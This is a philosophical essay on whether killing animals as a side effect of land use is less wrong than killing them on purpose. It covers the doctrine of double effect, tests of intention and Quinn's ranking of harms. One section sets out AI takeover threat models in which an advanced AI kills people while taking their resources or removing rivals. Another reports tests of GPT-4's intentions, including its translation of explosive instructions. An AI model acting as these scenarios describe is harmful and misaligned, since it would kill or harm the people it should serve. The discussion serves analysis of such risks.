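# Side-effect displacement and intended harm to weaker beings

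## How taking land kills animals, and why people might die the same way

People who clear, flood or farm land usually kill most of the animals on it. The deaths are usually a side effect of making something like pasture or a reservoir, not the goal. Displacement means taking over the land or resources that a being lives on, so that it dies, fails to breed or has to leave. Intended harm is harm that the agent aims at, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, as when a farmer poisons rats to save the grain.

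Many people think displacement is less wrong than intended harm, and some think it isn't wrong at all. The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in moral philosophy, gives them some support. It holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. The question matters for wild animals because displacement kills them in very large numbers. It also comes up in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), where several of the best-known warnings about advanced AI compare people's prospects to those of animals killed on a building site by builders who have nothing against them.

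### What clearing does to the animals

In *The invisible harm* (2017), the legal scholar Finn and the veterinary scientist Stephens reviewed the evidence on how land clearing affects individual animals in Australia. Clearing there mostly means stripping native bush with earth-moving machines or, over large areas, with a chain dragged between two tractors.

The first animals die during the clearing itself. A falling tree can crush the animals in its hollows, or the sudden stop when it lands can tear their organs. Bulldozers bury bandicoots, snakes and lizards alive. Workers then push the timber into heaps and burn or chip it, sometimes with animals still inside. Many animals do survive the felling. When the ecologist Rhind checked the hollows of trees felled by loggers in a Western Australian forest, 17% of the 65 possums there had died in the fall.

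Most of the animals that survive the clearing itself die from its effects. They have lost their food and cover, they are exposed to heat, cold and dry air that the vegetation used to moderate, and predators find them more easily. Many Australian species stay in their small patch even when there is bush next door. Animals that leave have to cross roads and open country, and the habitat they reach may already have residents of their own species, which fight the newcomers. Crowding also spreads disease. Some animals survive for months but leave no young, because starving mothers lose their litters or because there are no mates or nest hollows.

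In a forest that Tyndale-Biscoe and Smith studied in the 1960s, most gliders, which are tree-dwelling marsupials, escaped the falling trees, but the clear-felling still killed over 90% of the population. The majority lost weight, lost the young in their pouches and presumably died within a week. A rising reservoir has much the same effect. Slow and burrowing animals drown, and those that reach the new shoreline meet the same shortage of food and the same hostile residents.

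Finn and Stephens estimate that clearing kills more than 50 million mammals, birds and reptiles a year in Queensland and New South Wales combined. They multiplied published densities of animals per hectare by the area cleared, assuming that nearly every animal on it dies. The ecologists who devised the method defended that assumption by noting that there was no evidence of neighbouring bush holding more animals after a clearing. The total is rough, but it is more likely too low than too high, because those ecologists chose cautious densities and left out frogs and insects.

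### Killing that somebody aims at

The brushtail possum, one of the species in Rhind's felled trees, is killed deliberately in New Zealand. Settlers took it there from Australia in the nineteenth century to start a fur trade. It now strips native forest and carries bovine tuberculosis to cattle, so the authorities drop poisoned bait for it from aircraft. The poisoning would fail if every possum survived, whereas a logger in Western Australia would lose nothing if they all got out of their hollows unhurt.

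Deliberate killing also attracts more scrutiny. Beausoleil and colleagues, whose 2016 work Finn and Stephens cite, ranked the poisons used on New Zealand's possums by how badly each affects the animals' welfare. Australian regulators had no comparable procedure for land clearing, and Finn and Stephens wanted one. A glider that starves after clearing doesn't necessarily die more gently than a poisoned possum, since pest controllers can at least choose a faster poison.

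Both the logger and the poisoner have a place in the scheme that Fraser and MacRae (2011), in *Four types of activities that affect animals*, drew up for animal welfare science. They divide what people do to animals as follows:

- keeping them, on farms and in homes, laboratories and zoos;
- harming them deliberately, through slaughter, pest control, hunting and toxicology testing;
- harming them directly but without meaning to, through growing crops, transport and night-time lighting;
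- harming them indirectly by disturbing natural systems, through destroying habitat, introducing foreign species, pollution and climate change.

People who keep animals should improve their care, and people who kill them on purpose should avoid causing needless suffering. With unintended and indirect harm, somebody has to find out what the harm is and persuade people to notice it before anyone can look for a less damaging way to grow the same crop or build the same road.

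Fraser and MacRae thought that their field had focused too much on keeping animals and harming them deliberately. *Application of Fraser's "Practical" Ethic in Veterinary Practice* attributes the neglect of unintended harm to philosophers' bias towards studying intentional acts and to the difficulty of measuring unintended harm. Even for one of the simpler cases, birds that die by flying into windows in the United States, estimates range from 100 million to one billion a year. Fraser and MacRae held that the unintended harm people do often rivals or exceeds their deliberate harm.

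Land clearing is hard to place in this scheme. Fraser and MacRae list habitat destruction among the indirect harms, while *Animal Harms and Food Production* classifies clearing land for agriculture as a direct, unintended harm. Both are partly right, since the same bulldozer can crush one animal and leave another to starve. But how directly a harm comes about is a poor guide to whether it was intended. A poisoner can kill deliberately through a long chain of causes, while a careless driver can kill someone directly without meaning to. The moral question therefore needs terms that describe what the agent planned.

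### End, means, side effect, accident

A harm is an end when the agent wants it for its own sake, as when a driver swerves to kill a snake because he loathes snakes.

Harm is a means when the agent uses it to get something else. The New Zealand authorities need not dislike possums; they kill them to protect forests and keep cattle healthy. Ends and means both count as intended, so someone who poisons possums without ill feeling still intends their deaths.

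A foreseen side effect is a harm that the agent expects but that does not help achieve the aim. For example, a grazier who clears bush for pasture may expect gliders to die, but would get the same grass if they all survived. An unforeseen accident is a harm the agent did not expect, as when a builder checks a site, finds no animals, and then digs into a hibernating colony the check missed.

Clearing is rarely an accident in this sense. The Australian government's 2006 *State of the Environment* report said that "When land is cleared, everything that lives in it is killed." It offered the number of animals killed as an official indicator, though the 2011 and 2016 editions did not update it. Finn and Stephens accept that a person who clears land may not want the animals to suffer, but they argue that the suffering is inevitable, so a decision to clear is also a decision to kill most or all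 of the animals there. They call ignoring this suffering "wilful blindness". An individual landholder may never have thought about the gliders, in which case "foreseen" overstates what that landholder had in mind, but it is hard to say the same of the officials who issue the permits.

### Four versions of one valley

Real cases mix these relations together and differ in many other ways, so an invented case helps. Suppose a company is building a reservoir worth $100 million. It will flood 1,000 hectares of a valley where 20,000 small furred animals live. In every version of the case, the dam goes ahead, all the animals die, and they suffer the same amount.

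| Valley case | What happens | What the deaths are to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | The water rises and the animals drown. | A foreseen side effect: the deaths serve nothing |
| B | The animals burrow into the embankment and would weaken it, so the company poisons them first. | A means: harm by removal, to victims who are in the way |
| C | The company traps the animals and sells their fur to help pay for the dam. | A means: harm by use, to victims whose presence is profitable |
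| D | A manager who hates the animals has them killed before the water arrives. | An end: the manager wants them dead |

The numbers are made up but not unreasonably high. The valley holds 20 animals per hectare, while the Australian estimate of 50 million deaths over roughly 309,000 hectares works out to about 160 per hectare. The equal suffering is the least realistic part, but the example needs it to keep the outcome the same in every case. If A then seems less wrong than B, C or D, the reason must be the agent's relation to the deaths, not how many animals died or how painfully.

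Someone who judges acts only by their results will rate the four about equally, and may even put C slightly ahead because the fur pays for part of the dam. Many people would put C behind A for that same reason. They object to making money from the animals' deaths, and that objection doesn't apply when the company merely lets the water rise. Others will feel that the animals have no reason to care about the difference, since they drown or choke either way.

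Possums fit three of these cases, at least roughly. Loggers in Western Australia kill them as a side effect, New Zealand poisons them because they are an obstacle, and New Zealand trappers sell their fur.

### The anthill, the highway and the atoms

Writers on AI risk have used the same kind of example to explain how machines might kill people without malice. In October 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from Reddit users, in an exchange reproduced by Tegmark (2015) in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher asked what to tell students who pictured an evil, Terminator-style AI. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking replied. He said the teacher probably didn't step on ants out of spite, but that anyone running a hydroelectric scheme would think "too bad for the ants" and let the water cover an anthill in the valley.

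This matches case A, including the dam. In a later answer, Hawking explained why this might happen, crediting the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He said an extremely capable AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources because both help with almost any goal, and that this would cause trouble for "humans whose resources get taken away".

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used road building as his example. The film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei interviewed him between 2016 and 2019 for the documentary *iHuman*, according to the Guardian's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Sutskever did not expect a powerful AI to hate people. He said that humans love animals and feel a lot of affection for them, but when they want a highway between two cities "we are not asking the animals for permission". He thought that truly autonomous AI systems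 would by default have the same relationship with people. His example adds to Hawking's by showing that people can be fond of animals and still build roads that kill them.

The most quoted line comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This is closer to case C than to Hawking's point, though people often read it as a restatement of Hawking's. An AI that wants the atoms in a human body gains from the body being there, as the company gains from the fur, so the person's death is no longer a by-product of some other project. Yudkowsky later made a similar point in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, published in Caplan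 (2016). He said that an AI bent on making paperclips could turn people into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky, has described the danger in ways that fit three of the valley cases. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect", which is case A. His post *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes the atoms line, which is case C. It also gives a reason that fits case B. People who had built one superintelligent AI might build a rival to it, so the first would benefit from getting rid of them. The likelihood of these outcomes is in dispute. In a reply to that post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than to 99%.

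Hawking, Sutskever and Yudkowsky were all predicting that a machine could kill people without being hostile, not excusing the machine for doing so. But the anthill and highway comparisons are persuasive partly because listeners have done something similar, or benefited from it, and don't feel like murderers. Hawking relied on this when he assumed that his questioner didn't hate ants.

If the valley held a town instead of an anthill, saying "too bad" would be appalling. Perhaps that is only because people matter so much more than ants, and an engineer who floods the town without wanting anyone dead still does something less bad than one who poisons it. Or perhaps the engineer was less innocent than he seemed when the victims were ants. Is case A less wrong than cases B, C and D, and would it be if the 20,000 in the valley were people?

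## The doctrine of double effect and the tests for what is intended

Anyone who thinks it less wrong to let the valley's animals drown (case A) than to poison them (case B) must explain the difference, since the animals die either way. The oldest answer comes from an argument about self-defence. Augustine, the early Christian bishop, held that a private person may not kill an attacker to save his own life. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, disagreed in the *Summa Theologica* article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* He argued that one act can have two effects, and that the agent may intend only one of them while the other is "beside the intention". A man who fights off an attacker may save his own life and also kill the attacker. If he intends only to save himself, Aquinas held, he has done nothing unlawful.

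Aquinas set limits on this. A man who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully even if his intention is good. Only people with public authority, such as soldiers, may set out to kill an attacker, and even they sin if they act from private hatred. In the next article, on killing by chance, Aquinas adds that someone who pursues a lawful occupation without due care is still guilty if a person dies as a result. Historians disagree about whether he meant to state a general principle, but later theologians built one on the passage on self-defence.

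### The conditions and the two bombers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two modern versions, one from the New Catholic Encyclopedia and one that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. They differ slightly in wording, but under both a person may do something that will have a good effect and a bad one if:

1. the act itself is good, or at least morally neutral;
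2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means by which the good one comes about;
4. the reason for letting the bad effect happen is serious enough to make up for it.

The New Catholic Encyclopedia adds that someone who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Traditional Catholic teaching absolutely forbids killing an innocent person as a means. Some secular philosophers hold a weaker version, in which an intended harm needs a stronger justification than the same harm caused as a side effect.

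The standard illustration, a pair of bomber pilots, has a basis in history. Di Nucci recounts in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that British orders in June 1940 still required crews to identify and aim at particular targets. By November, Bomber Command had instructions to aim at the centre of a city and its built-up areas rather than the dockyards or aircraft factories.

The philosopher Michael Bratman wrote the best-known version of the example, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the enemy population and weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to the school, knowing that he will kill the children inside the school. He has worried a lot about this and concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. The two raids kill the same children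 and do the same damage to the enemy's war effort. According to the doctrine, Strategic Bomber's raid may be permissible, but Terror Bomber's is not.

The doctrine of double effect allows some harms that someone causes as a means. For example, a surgeon may amputate a leg to save a patient's life. The doctrine also doesn't excuse every harmful side effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine can't defend himself by saying he only wanted to relieve the pain.

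### Case A, condition by condition

The company in case A seems to meet the first condition if its act is described as filling a reservoir, which is morally neutral in itself, but not if it is described, just as truly, as killing 20,000 animals. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a similar difficulty about surgery in his 1980 lectures, *Morality and Consequences*. He argued that a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb kills the unborn child just as surely as one who crushes its head to save a woman in labour. If killing is the forbidden act, both surgeons commit it. The company can pass the first condition only if the kind of act it performs depends on its aim. Aquinas believed that it does, but a critic can reject that view.

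On the second condition, nobody at the company wants the animals dead. But under the New Catholic Encyclopedia's addition to that condition, the company should trap and move the animals beforehand if that would let it fill the reservoir without drowning them. How much it has to spend on moving them is a question of due care.

The third condition is the easiest to apply. The reservoir would hold the same water if the valley had been empty, so the drowning does not help bring about the benefit. Cases B and C fail this condition, because the animals' deaths keep the embankment sound in B and bring in money from the fur in C. Case D has already failed, because the manager wants the animals dead.

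The remaining question, under the fourth condition, is whether $100 million is a good enough reason to drown 20,000 animals. The first three conditions don't bear on this. A company that meets them has shown only that its act could be justified. The case against B and C is also incomplete. The theologians who developed the doctrine had human victims in mind, so failing the third condition makes the poisoning wrong only if there is a rule against killing animals as a means, and many people doubt that there is.

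Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives several reasons why a moral rule should depend so heavily on what people intend. One of them fits land use well. She argues that every choice damages or neglects something. If she spends the evening on a paper and turns down a dinner invitation, she does a little harm to a friendship. An absolute rule against causing any foreseen damage would be impossible to keep, whereas people can always refrain from choosing a particular harm. Farming is a clear case of unavoidable damage, since hardly any crop could be grown without some harm to the animals in the field.

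### Would the plan fail if the animals lived?

All this assumes that one can tell what an agent intends. Philosophers have mostly tested for intention by asking what the agent would have done if the facts had been different.

Bennett imagined asking each pilot whether he would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. He noticed that the factory bomber might say yes, although it seems that only the terror bomber should. The factory bomber believes he can't destroy the factory without killing civilians, so if he imagines that none will die, he should conclude that his bombs will miss. The same problem arises for the manager in case A, because if no animal is going to drown, presumably the water isn't going to rise.

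Bennett's solution was to change only each man's beliefs about the deaths and about anything the deaths would cause. The manager in case A still believes that the water will rise, so he still floods the valley. The manager in case B has to suppose that live animals are still tunnelling into the embankment and that it will fail, so he would no longer use the poison.

The same difference appears when victims survive. A terror bomber who sees a civilian staggering out of the rubble has a reason to drop another bomb, while a pilot who was aiming at the factory can be glad the civilian is alive. In case B, workers who find live animals in the embankment put down more bait. In case A, a boat crew that sees animals swimming for the new shoreline has no reason to stop them. Bennett accepted that this showed a real difference in what the two pilots intended, but he did not think it made either of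 them morally better.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman examined the role of intention in planning, before the outcome is known. Someone who intends to do a thing has to work out how to do it and reject plans that would interfere with it. Terror Bomber must decide which bomb will kill the children and when to drop it. If a useful troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he has a reason not to order it. Strategic Bomber has no such reason, even if he has thought a lot about the children.

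The company in case C has to plan around its animals in this way. It needs to know where they run and when their fur is thickest, and it will put off blasting the spillway if the noise would drive them out of the valley before the trappers arrive. The company in case A may know just as much about the animals. It may have paid for a survey and argued for months over whether the dam was worth their lives. But it times the filling by the rainfall, and would keep the same timetable if the animals weren't there.

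### The same tests in numbers

AI researchers want a definition of intention that they can apply to a machine without first settling whether it has a mind, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers one. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it would have done just as well by choosing another available action, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome.

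In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be wrecked anyway, he would want the fire just as much, so he doesn't intend to wreck it.

The valley cases work the same way with figures added, here in millions of dollars. In case A, flooding is worth 100 to the company and not flooding is worth 0. In case B, the poison costs 5, so poisoning and then flooding is worth 95. Flooding without poisoning is worth 20, because the embankment fails.

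| What the company does | The alternative | Outcome guaranteed | The alternative is then worth | Does the company intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: floods (100) | Not flooding (0) | The animals are dead | 0 | No |
| A: floods (100) | Not flooding (0) | The valley is full of water | 100 | Yes |
| B: poisons, then floods (95) | Flooding alone (20) | The animals are dead | 100 | Yes |
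| B: poisons, then floods (95) | Flooding alone (20) | The animals are gone, alive elsewhere | 100 | Yes |

Guaranteeing an outcome means imagining that it happens whatever the agent does. Suppose a disease kills every animal in the valley the week before work starts. In case A, the company still has to flood the valley, because a dry valley full of dead animals is worth no more to it than one full of live animals. In case B, the disease replaces the poison at no cost. Flooding alone is now worth 100, which is more than 95, so the company cancels the poison.

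The definition also avoids the problem Bennett ran into with his question. Ward and colleagues use causal diagrams, and when they fix an outcome, they change what follows from it but leave its normal causes alone. Bennett had reached much the same solution in words.

Agents often have several reasons at once, so Ward and colleagues refined the definition. They consider which outcomes would have to be guaranteed under the alternative to make it as good as the agent's choice, and the agent intends every outcome in the smallest set that is enough. This can give a different answer from asking whether the plan would fail without an outcome. Suppose that drowning the animals in case A also saves the company $1 million in repairs to nearby roads, which the animals used to undermine. Flooding is now worth 101. Not flooding would be worth 100 with only the water guaranteed, 1 with only the deaths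 guaranteed, and 101 with both, so the company counts as intending the deaths. Yet if it learned that every animal would survive, it would still flood the valley for the other 100. Under this definition, a small welcome bonus therefore counts as intended, though many people would say that the company merely didn't mind the deaths.

One can ask a company's managers what they intended, but to find out what a machine intends, Ward and colleagues suggest changing its circumstances and watching whether its behaviour changes. They tried this on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to get emergency help and not to self-treat. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

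In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach him. Ward and colleagues left open whether it had. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named C-4, in which case it didn't mean to teach him. Or it may have known all along and become more cautious because of the new wording, in which case the literal reading may be right. They concluded that the method works only if the observer and the system agree on what causes what.

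### Dead, or merely gone

The last row of the table raises a serious difficulty. The company in case B would be just as happy if the animals were alive in the next valley. It could claim that it intends only to get them out of the embankment, and that their deaths are an unfortunate side effect of the cheapest way to do that. If so, B passes the second and third conditions just as A does, and the doctrine no longer separates them. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Stuchlik (2021) explains in *The Closeness Problem* that intentions are so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever needs to intend the harm itself.

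Philippa Foot gave the classic example in 1967. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers who have dynamite. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp quote the excuse she imagined the explorers giving, that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say where to draw the line.

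Bennett extended the problem to the terror bomber. To break the enemy's morale, the bomber only needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" for long enough that everyone believes they are dead. If they all came back to life after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. He knows that this is impossible, but knowing that a harm will follow is not the same as intending it. Bennett thought it absurd to conclude that the bomber doesn't intend the deaths, but he also thought this followed from the only workable account of intention he knew. He concluded that "intended as a means" was too shaky an idea to carry much moral weight.

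The result of the numerical test depends on how one draws the causal diagram, so the difficulty remains. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision through that outcome to something it values. In the table I assumed that the poison works by killing the animals, so their deaths are part of that chain. Suppose instead that the bait paralyses them within minutes and kills them overnight, and that the embankment needs protecting only until evening, when the concrete sets. The paralysis saves the embankment, and the deaths come too late to affect it. If the animals were certain to die overnight even without the poison, they would still dig all day, and flooding without the poison would still be worth 20. By this test the company no longer intends the deaths, although it has put out poison that it knows will kill all 20,000 animals.

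The simplest of several replies from defenders of the doctrine is that the harm is the means the agent actually chose. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, points out that something has to make the civilians look dead. The terror bomber could have tried holograms, but he chose to kill the civilians. Alexander Pruss gives the same reply in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, though he thinks it fails in more elaborate cases. The reply works for the ordinary poison in case B, where the company could have used traps or a fence but chose to kill.

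It doesn't work for the slow bait. Delaney discusses a similar case from the philosopher Mark Johnston. An enemy leadership in an impregnable fortress will surrender if its screens show nuclear explosions over civilian targets. The screens register only the explosions, so the deaths do nothing to bring about the surrender and aren't the chosen means to anything.

For such cases Delaney falls back on closeness itself. He argues that some effects are so tightly bound up with what an agent does that no rational person could intend one without intending the other, as with exploding a nuclear weapon over a town and killing the people in it. He rejects the broader view that people intend everything they seriously considered before acting, which would imply that Strategic Bomber also intends to kill the children. But he admits that his notion of closeness is vague, so he endorses it only with reservations.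 He also warns against deciding first which acts are wrong and then classifying their effects as intended or foreseen to match.

The vagueness of "too close" matters in the valley case. If exploding a bomb over people is too close to killing them, one might say the same about flooding a burrow with an animal inside it. A standard loose enough to cover every version of B may also cover A.

FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, tries to make the standard more precise by separating what an intended effect consists of from what it merely causes. This gives plausible answers in the simpler cases. In the explorers' case, blowing the man to pieces constitutes his death. Water rising in a valley only causes animals to drown, and some of them might swim clear. The slow bait still looks like a side-effect case on this approach, since the paralysis and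 the death are separate events hours apart.

Other defenders accept the narrow view of intention and its results. Moschella says that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to absorb the blast and not to die, even though absorbing it will almost certainly kill him. Jeff McMahan, in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), describes followers of Aquinas who would say much the same about a man who stops an attacker at close range with a flame-thrower. In their view, he can intend only to disable the attacker while knowing that he will burn him to death. These defenders can still condemn the company with the slow bait, but only on grounds of proportion and care, not on the doctrine's special objection to harmful means.

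Warren Quinn instead restated the doctrine so that it depends on whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in the plan, whether or not the harm itself is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds "no clear resolution" of the closeness problem, and Lee argues in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* that its strongest form is an unsolved dilemma.

The problem affects findings that a harm is a side effect more than findings that it is a means. Someone who poisons animals can often redescribe their deaths as a side effect, but nobody can plausibly redescribe the drownings in the original case A as a means, because the company gets nothing from them. So when the tests show that a harm is useful to the agent, that is fairly good evidence that the agent isn't in the company's position in A. When they show that the harm is a side effect, one should check whether the aim has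 been described too narrowly.

### Anscombe's warning

Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher whose account of intention Bennett relied on, was a Catholic who thought the doctrine was indispensable and that people had abused it for three hundred years. *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*, in First Things, quotes her at length. She argued that Christianity forbids certain acts whatever the consequences, and that this makes no sense if people are as answerable for what they foresee as for what they do. Suppose an innocent person will die unless I do something wicked. If I am answerable for the death, refusing makes me a murderer, and all I can do is weigh one evil against the other.

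She traced the abuse to a mistaken picture of the mind that took hold in the seventeenth century. It treats an intention as an inner act that a person can produce at will, so anyone can make a deed lawful by directing his intention elsewhere. She wrote that this means "making a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to be doing. One of her examples is a devout bomber who tells himself that the bloodshed in the city below is accidental. She also knew a Catholic boy whose schoolmaster had told him it was an accident that the victims of the atomic bombs were in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

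Anscombe thought it nonsense for people to deny that they intend the means they have chosen. The managers in case B can sincerely say that they only want a sound embankment, but the company ordered enough poison for 20,000 animals and sent people out to lay it. Bennett's question and Ward's definition offer some protection against such denials, because the answers depend on what the agent would do in other circumstances, not on what it tells itself. But someone has to describe the outcomes before applying either test, and a manager who describes the animals as "gone" instead of "dead" is already close to the kind of denial Anscombe objected to.

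### What the tests leave open

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, somebody steers a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track where it kills a workman. If you think he intended the workman's death, but would call it a side effect had he been saving five people, your disapproval may explain the difference. Likewise, someone who hates dams may feel sure that the company in case A intends to kill the animals, while someone who wants the water may feel sure that it doesn't.

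The tests also depend on what the agent believes, so they can favour people who avoid finding out. A company that surveys the valley foresees 20,000 deaths, while one that doesn't may foresee none, and the tests can't put the second company in a worse position than the first. Finn and Stephens's complaint about wilful blindness in land clearing is partly about this problem, and dealing with it requires a duty to investigate.

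Calling a death a side effect also doesn't show that it is a minor wrong. Ward and colleagues say that their definition covers direct intent, while the law also has a concept of indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Their example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the aircraft. By their definition he doesn't intend the passengers' deaths, just as the company in case A doesn't intend the animals' deaths, but he is still a murderer. Anyone who condemns him and excuses the company needs to point to another difference between them, perhaps the value of their goals or the fact that the company's victims are animals.

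Di Nucci also notes that the story of the two bombers doesn't say what each pilot thinks would work. If both believe that bombing the plant and bombing the school would weaken the enemy equally, then Terror Bomber has chosen to target children when he had a better option, and that is enough to condemn him without the doctrine. If instead each believes that only his own plan would work, Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school had he shared Terror Bomber's beliefs. Similarly, the company in case A drowns its animals as a side effect because they happen not to dig in embankments, and the tests don't show that it would have hesitated to poison them if they did.

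## Using a victim, removing an obstacle, or ignoring a bystander

The company that lays slow bait in the valley knows the bait will kill 20,000 animals, yet it can truthfully say that only their paralysis helps it. The American philosopher Warren Quinn thought he could avoid this difficulty, the closeness problem, by changing the question. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because involving them serves the agent's purpose, and whether that involvement harms them. This replaced the question of whether the agent intends the harm.

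Quinn called the harm direct if the answer to both is yes, and indirect otherwise. The company with the slow bait wants the animals to eat it, and eating it kills them, so the harm is direct whatever the company thinks about their deaths. Terror Bomber wants his bombs to hit the children in the school, so that harm is also direct, even if he only needs them to look dead. Strategic Bomber and the company in case A don't need anything to happen to their victims, so the harm they cause is indirect.

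Quinn also answered a case that he credited to the philosopher David Lewis. In this case, which is much like Johnston's fortress, a bomber needs enemy leaders only to see his bombs explode over a city. Quinn replied that the bomber still needs the bombs to explode over the people there, which involves them in his plan. Fischer and colleagues then changed the case so that the leaders surrender because of an optical illusion that the plane creates on its final approach, when the bombs are already certain to drop. This bomber needs nothing from the people below, so the harm is indirect, but hardly anyone would think his raid easier to justify. Quinn's question makes the closeness problem much smaller but doesn't quite remove it.

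### Why use might be worse than removal

Quinn divided direct harm into opportunistic harm, which uses the victim, as in case C, and eliminative harm, which removes an obstacle, as in case B. Other things being equal, he thought opportunistic harm was the hardest to justify, followed by eliminative harm and then side-effect harm. He thought direct harm could sometimes be justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that it takes a greater benefit to offset direct harm than the same harm caused indirectly.

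Quinn's reason concerns the agent's attitude. Someone who causes harm as a side effect treats the victims' lives as mattering less than his goal, which Quinn already found questionable. Someone who harms directly also assumes that he may give the victims a role in achieving it. Quinn wrote that he treats them "as if they were then and there for his purposes". Quinn thought that if people can serve a goal only by losing their life, freedom or bodily integrity, they should normally serve it only by choice.

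This explains the objection to use better than the objection to removal. The company in case C would have been poorer if the valley had been empty, so it profits from the animals. The company in case B ends up no better off than it would have been in an empty valley. It refuses to be made worse off by the animals, which seems less presumptuous than making money from them, but it still does something to them to get its way. This leaves open whether such a presumption can wrong an animal.

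Steinhoff (2018), in *Wild Goose Chase*, denies that using someone and harming him as a side effect express different attitudes towards him. He imagines a villain who will kill ten children unless Steinhoff slaps the innocent man next to him. Steinhoff slaps the man, and so uses him, but he doesn't think the man exists for his purposes. He thinks the man's right not to be slapped has to give way to ten lives. In a variant, the villain demands only a slapping movement in the air, and the man's face happens to be in the way. Steinhoff says he could regret both slaps equally and apologise for them in the same words.

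That is a fair point about attitudes, but the example is a weak test of Quinn's ranking. When one slap saves ten lives, both slaps are so clearly justified that a modest difference between them wouldn't show. Steinhoff's other objection is harder to answer. Quinn objects that the person who uses a victim makes an extra presumption, but the person who harms as a side effect also makes one, since he presumes that he may harm someone for nothing. People say they want to win a war so that their soldiers won't have died in vain. By that reasoning, the drowned animals in case A have a complaint that the trapped ones in case C lack, because their deaths don't even provide anyone with a coat.

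### Slaughter, milk, pests and harvest

Tank and Thiele (2019), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Killing Animals for Food*, applied Quinn's ranking to farming. They started from the problem that feeding the world's population unavoidably kills animals. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan's principles for such situations amount in practice to killing as few animals as possible. Tank and Thiele wanted a rule that also considered how the animals come to die.

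They separate use from removal by asking how the agent would react if the animal suddenly vanished. If that would be bad news, the animal is an opportunity and killing it is use, whereas if it would be good news, the animal is a difficulty and killing it is removal. The question matters only when the agent means to do the thing that harms the animal.

Slaughter is the clearest case of using a victim, because a butcher whose pig disappears has no meat. The same is true of hunting for meat. In German national parks, though, hunters shoot deer because there are too few large predators to control them, and too many deer would damage most of the young trees. A hunter who cares only about the forest would be glad if the deer vanished, so she kills them to remove an obstacle, even if somebody later eats the venison.

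Many hunters kill deer both to protect the forest and to get meat. Tank and Thiele suggest two ways of judging them. The simpler is to go by the worst of the hunter's aims, so that any wish for the meat makes the killing a case of using the deer. The other is to ignore aims that made no difference. If the hunter would have killed the deer to protect the forest anyway, she is removing an obstacle. The first approach has the odd result that a hunter who also wants the meat does something harder to justify than one who leaves the carcass to rot.

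Milk is a harder case. Farmers kill most dairy cows once the cows give too little milk to be profitable. If the only point is to stop paying for feed and shelter, this is removal. But farmers also sell the carcass, so Tank and Thiele compare the sale price with the cost of slaughter. Suppose slaughter costs $150. If the carcass sells for $600, the farmer would be sorry to find the cow gone, and killing her is use. If it sells for $50, he would be relieved, and killing her is removal. The moral category can therefore change with the price of a carcass. This is hard to believe, because neither the cow's death nor the farmer's attitude to her has changed.

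Tank and Thiele mention pesticides but don't classify them. By their definitions, a farmer who poisons the mice in his grain store kills them by removal. If an owl eats a poisoned mouse and dies, its death is a side effect, since the farmer gains nothing from poisoning owls.

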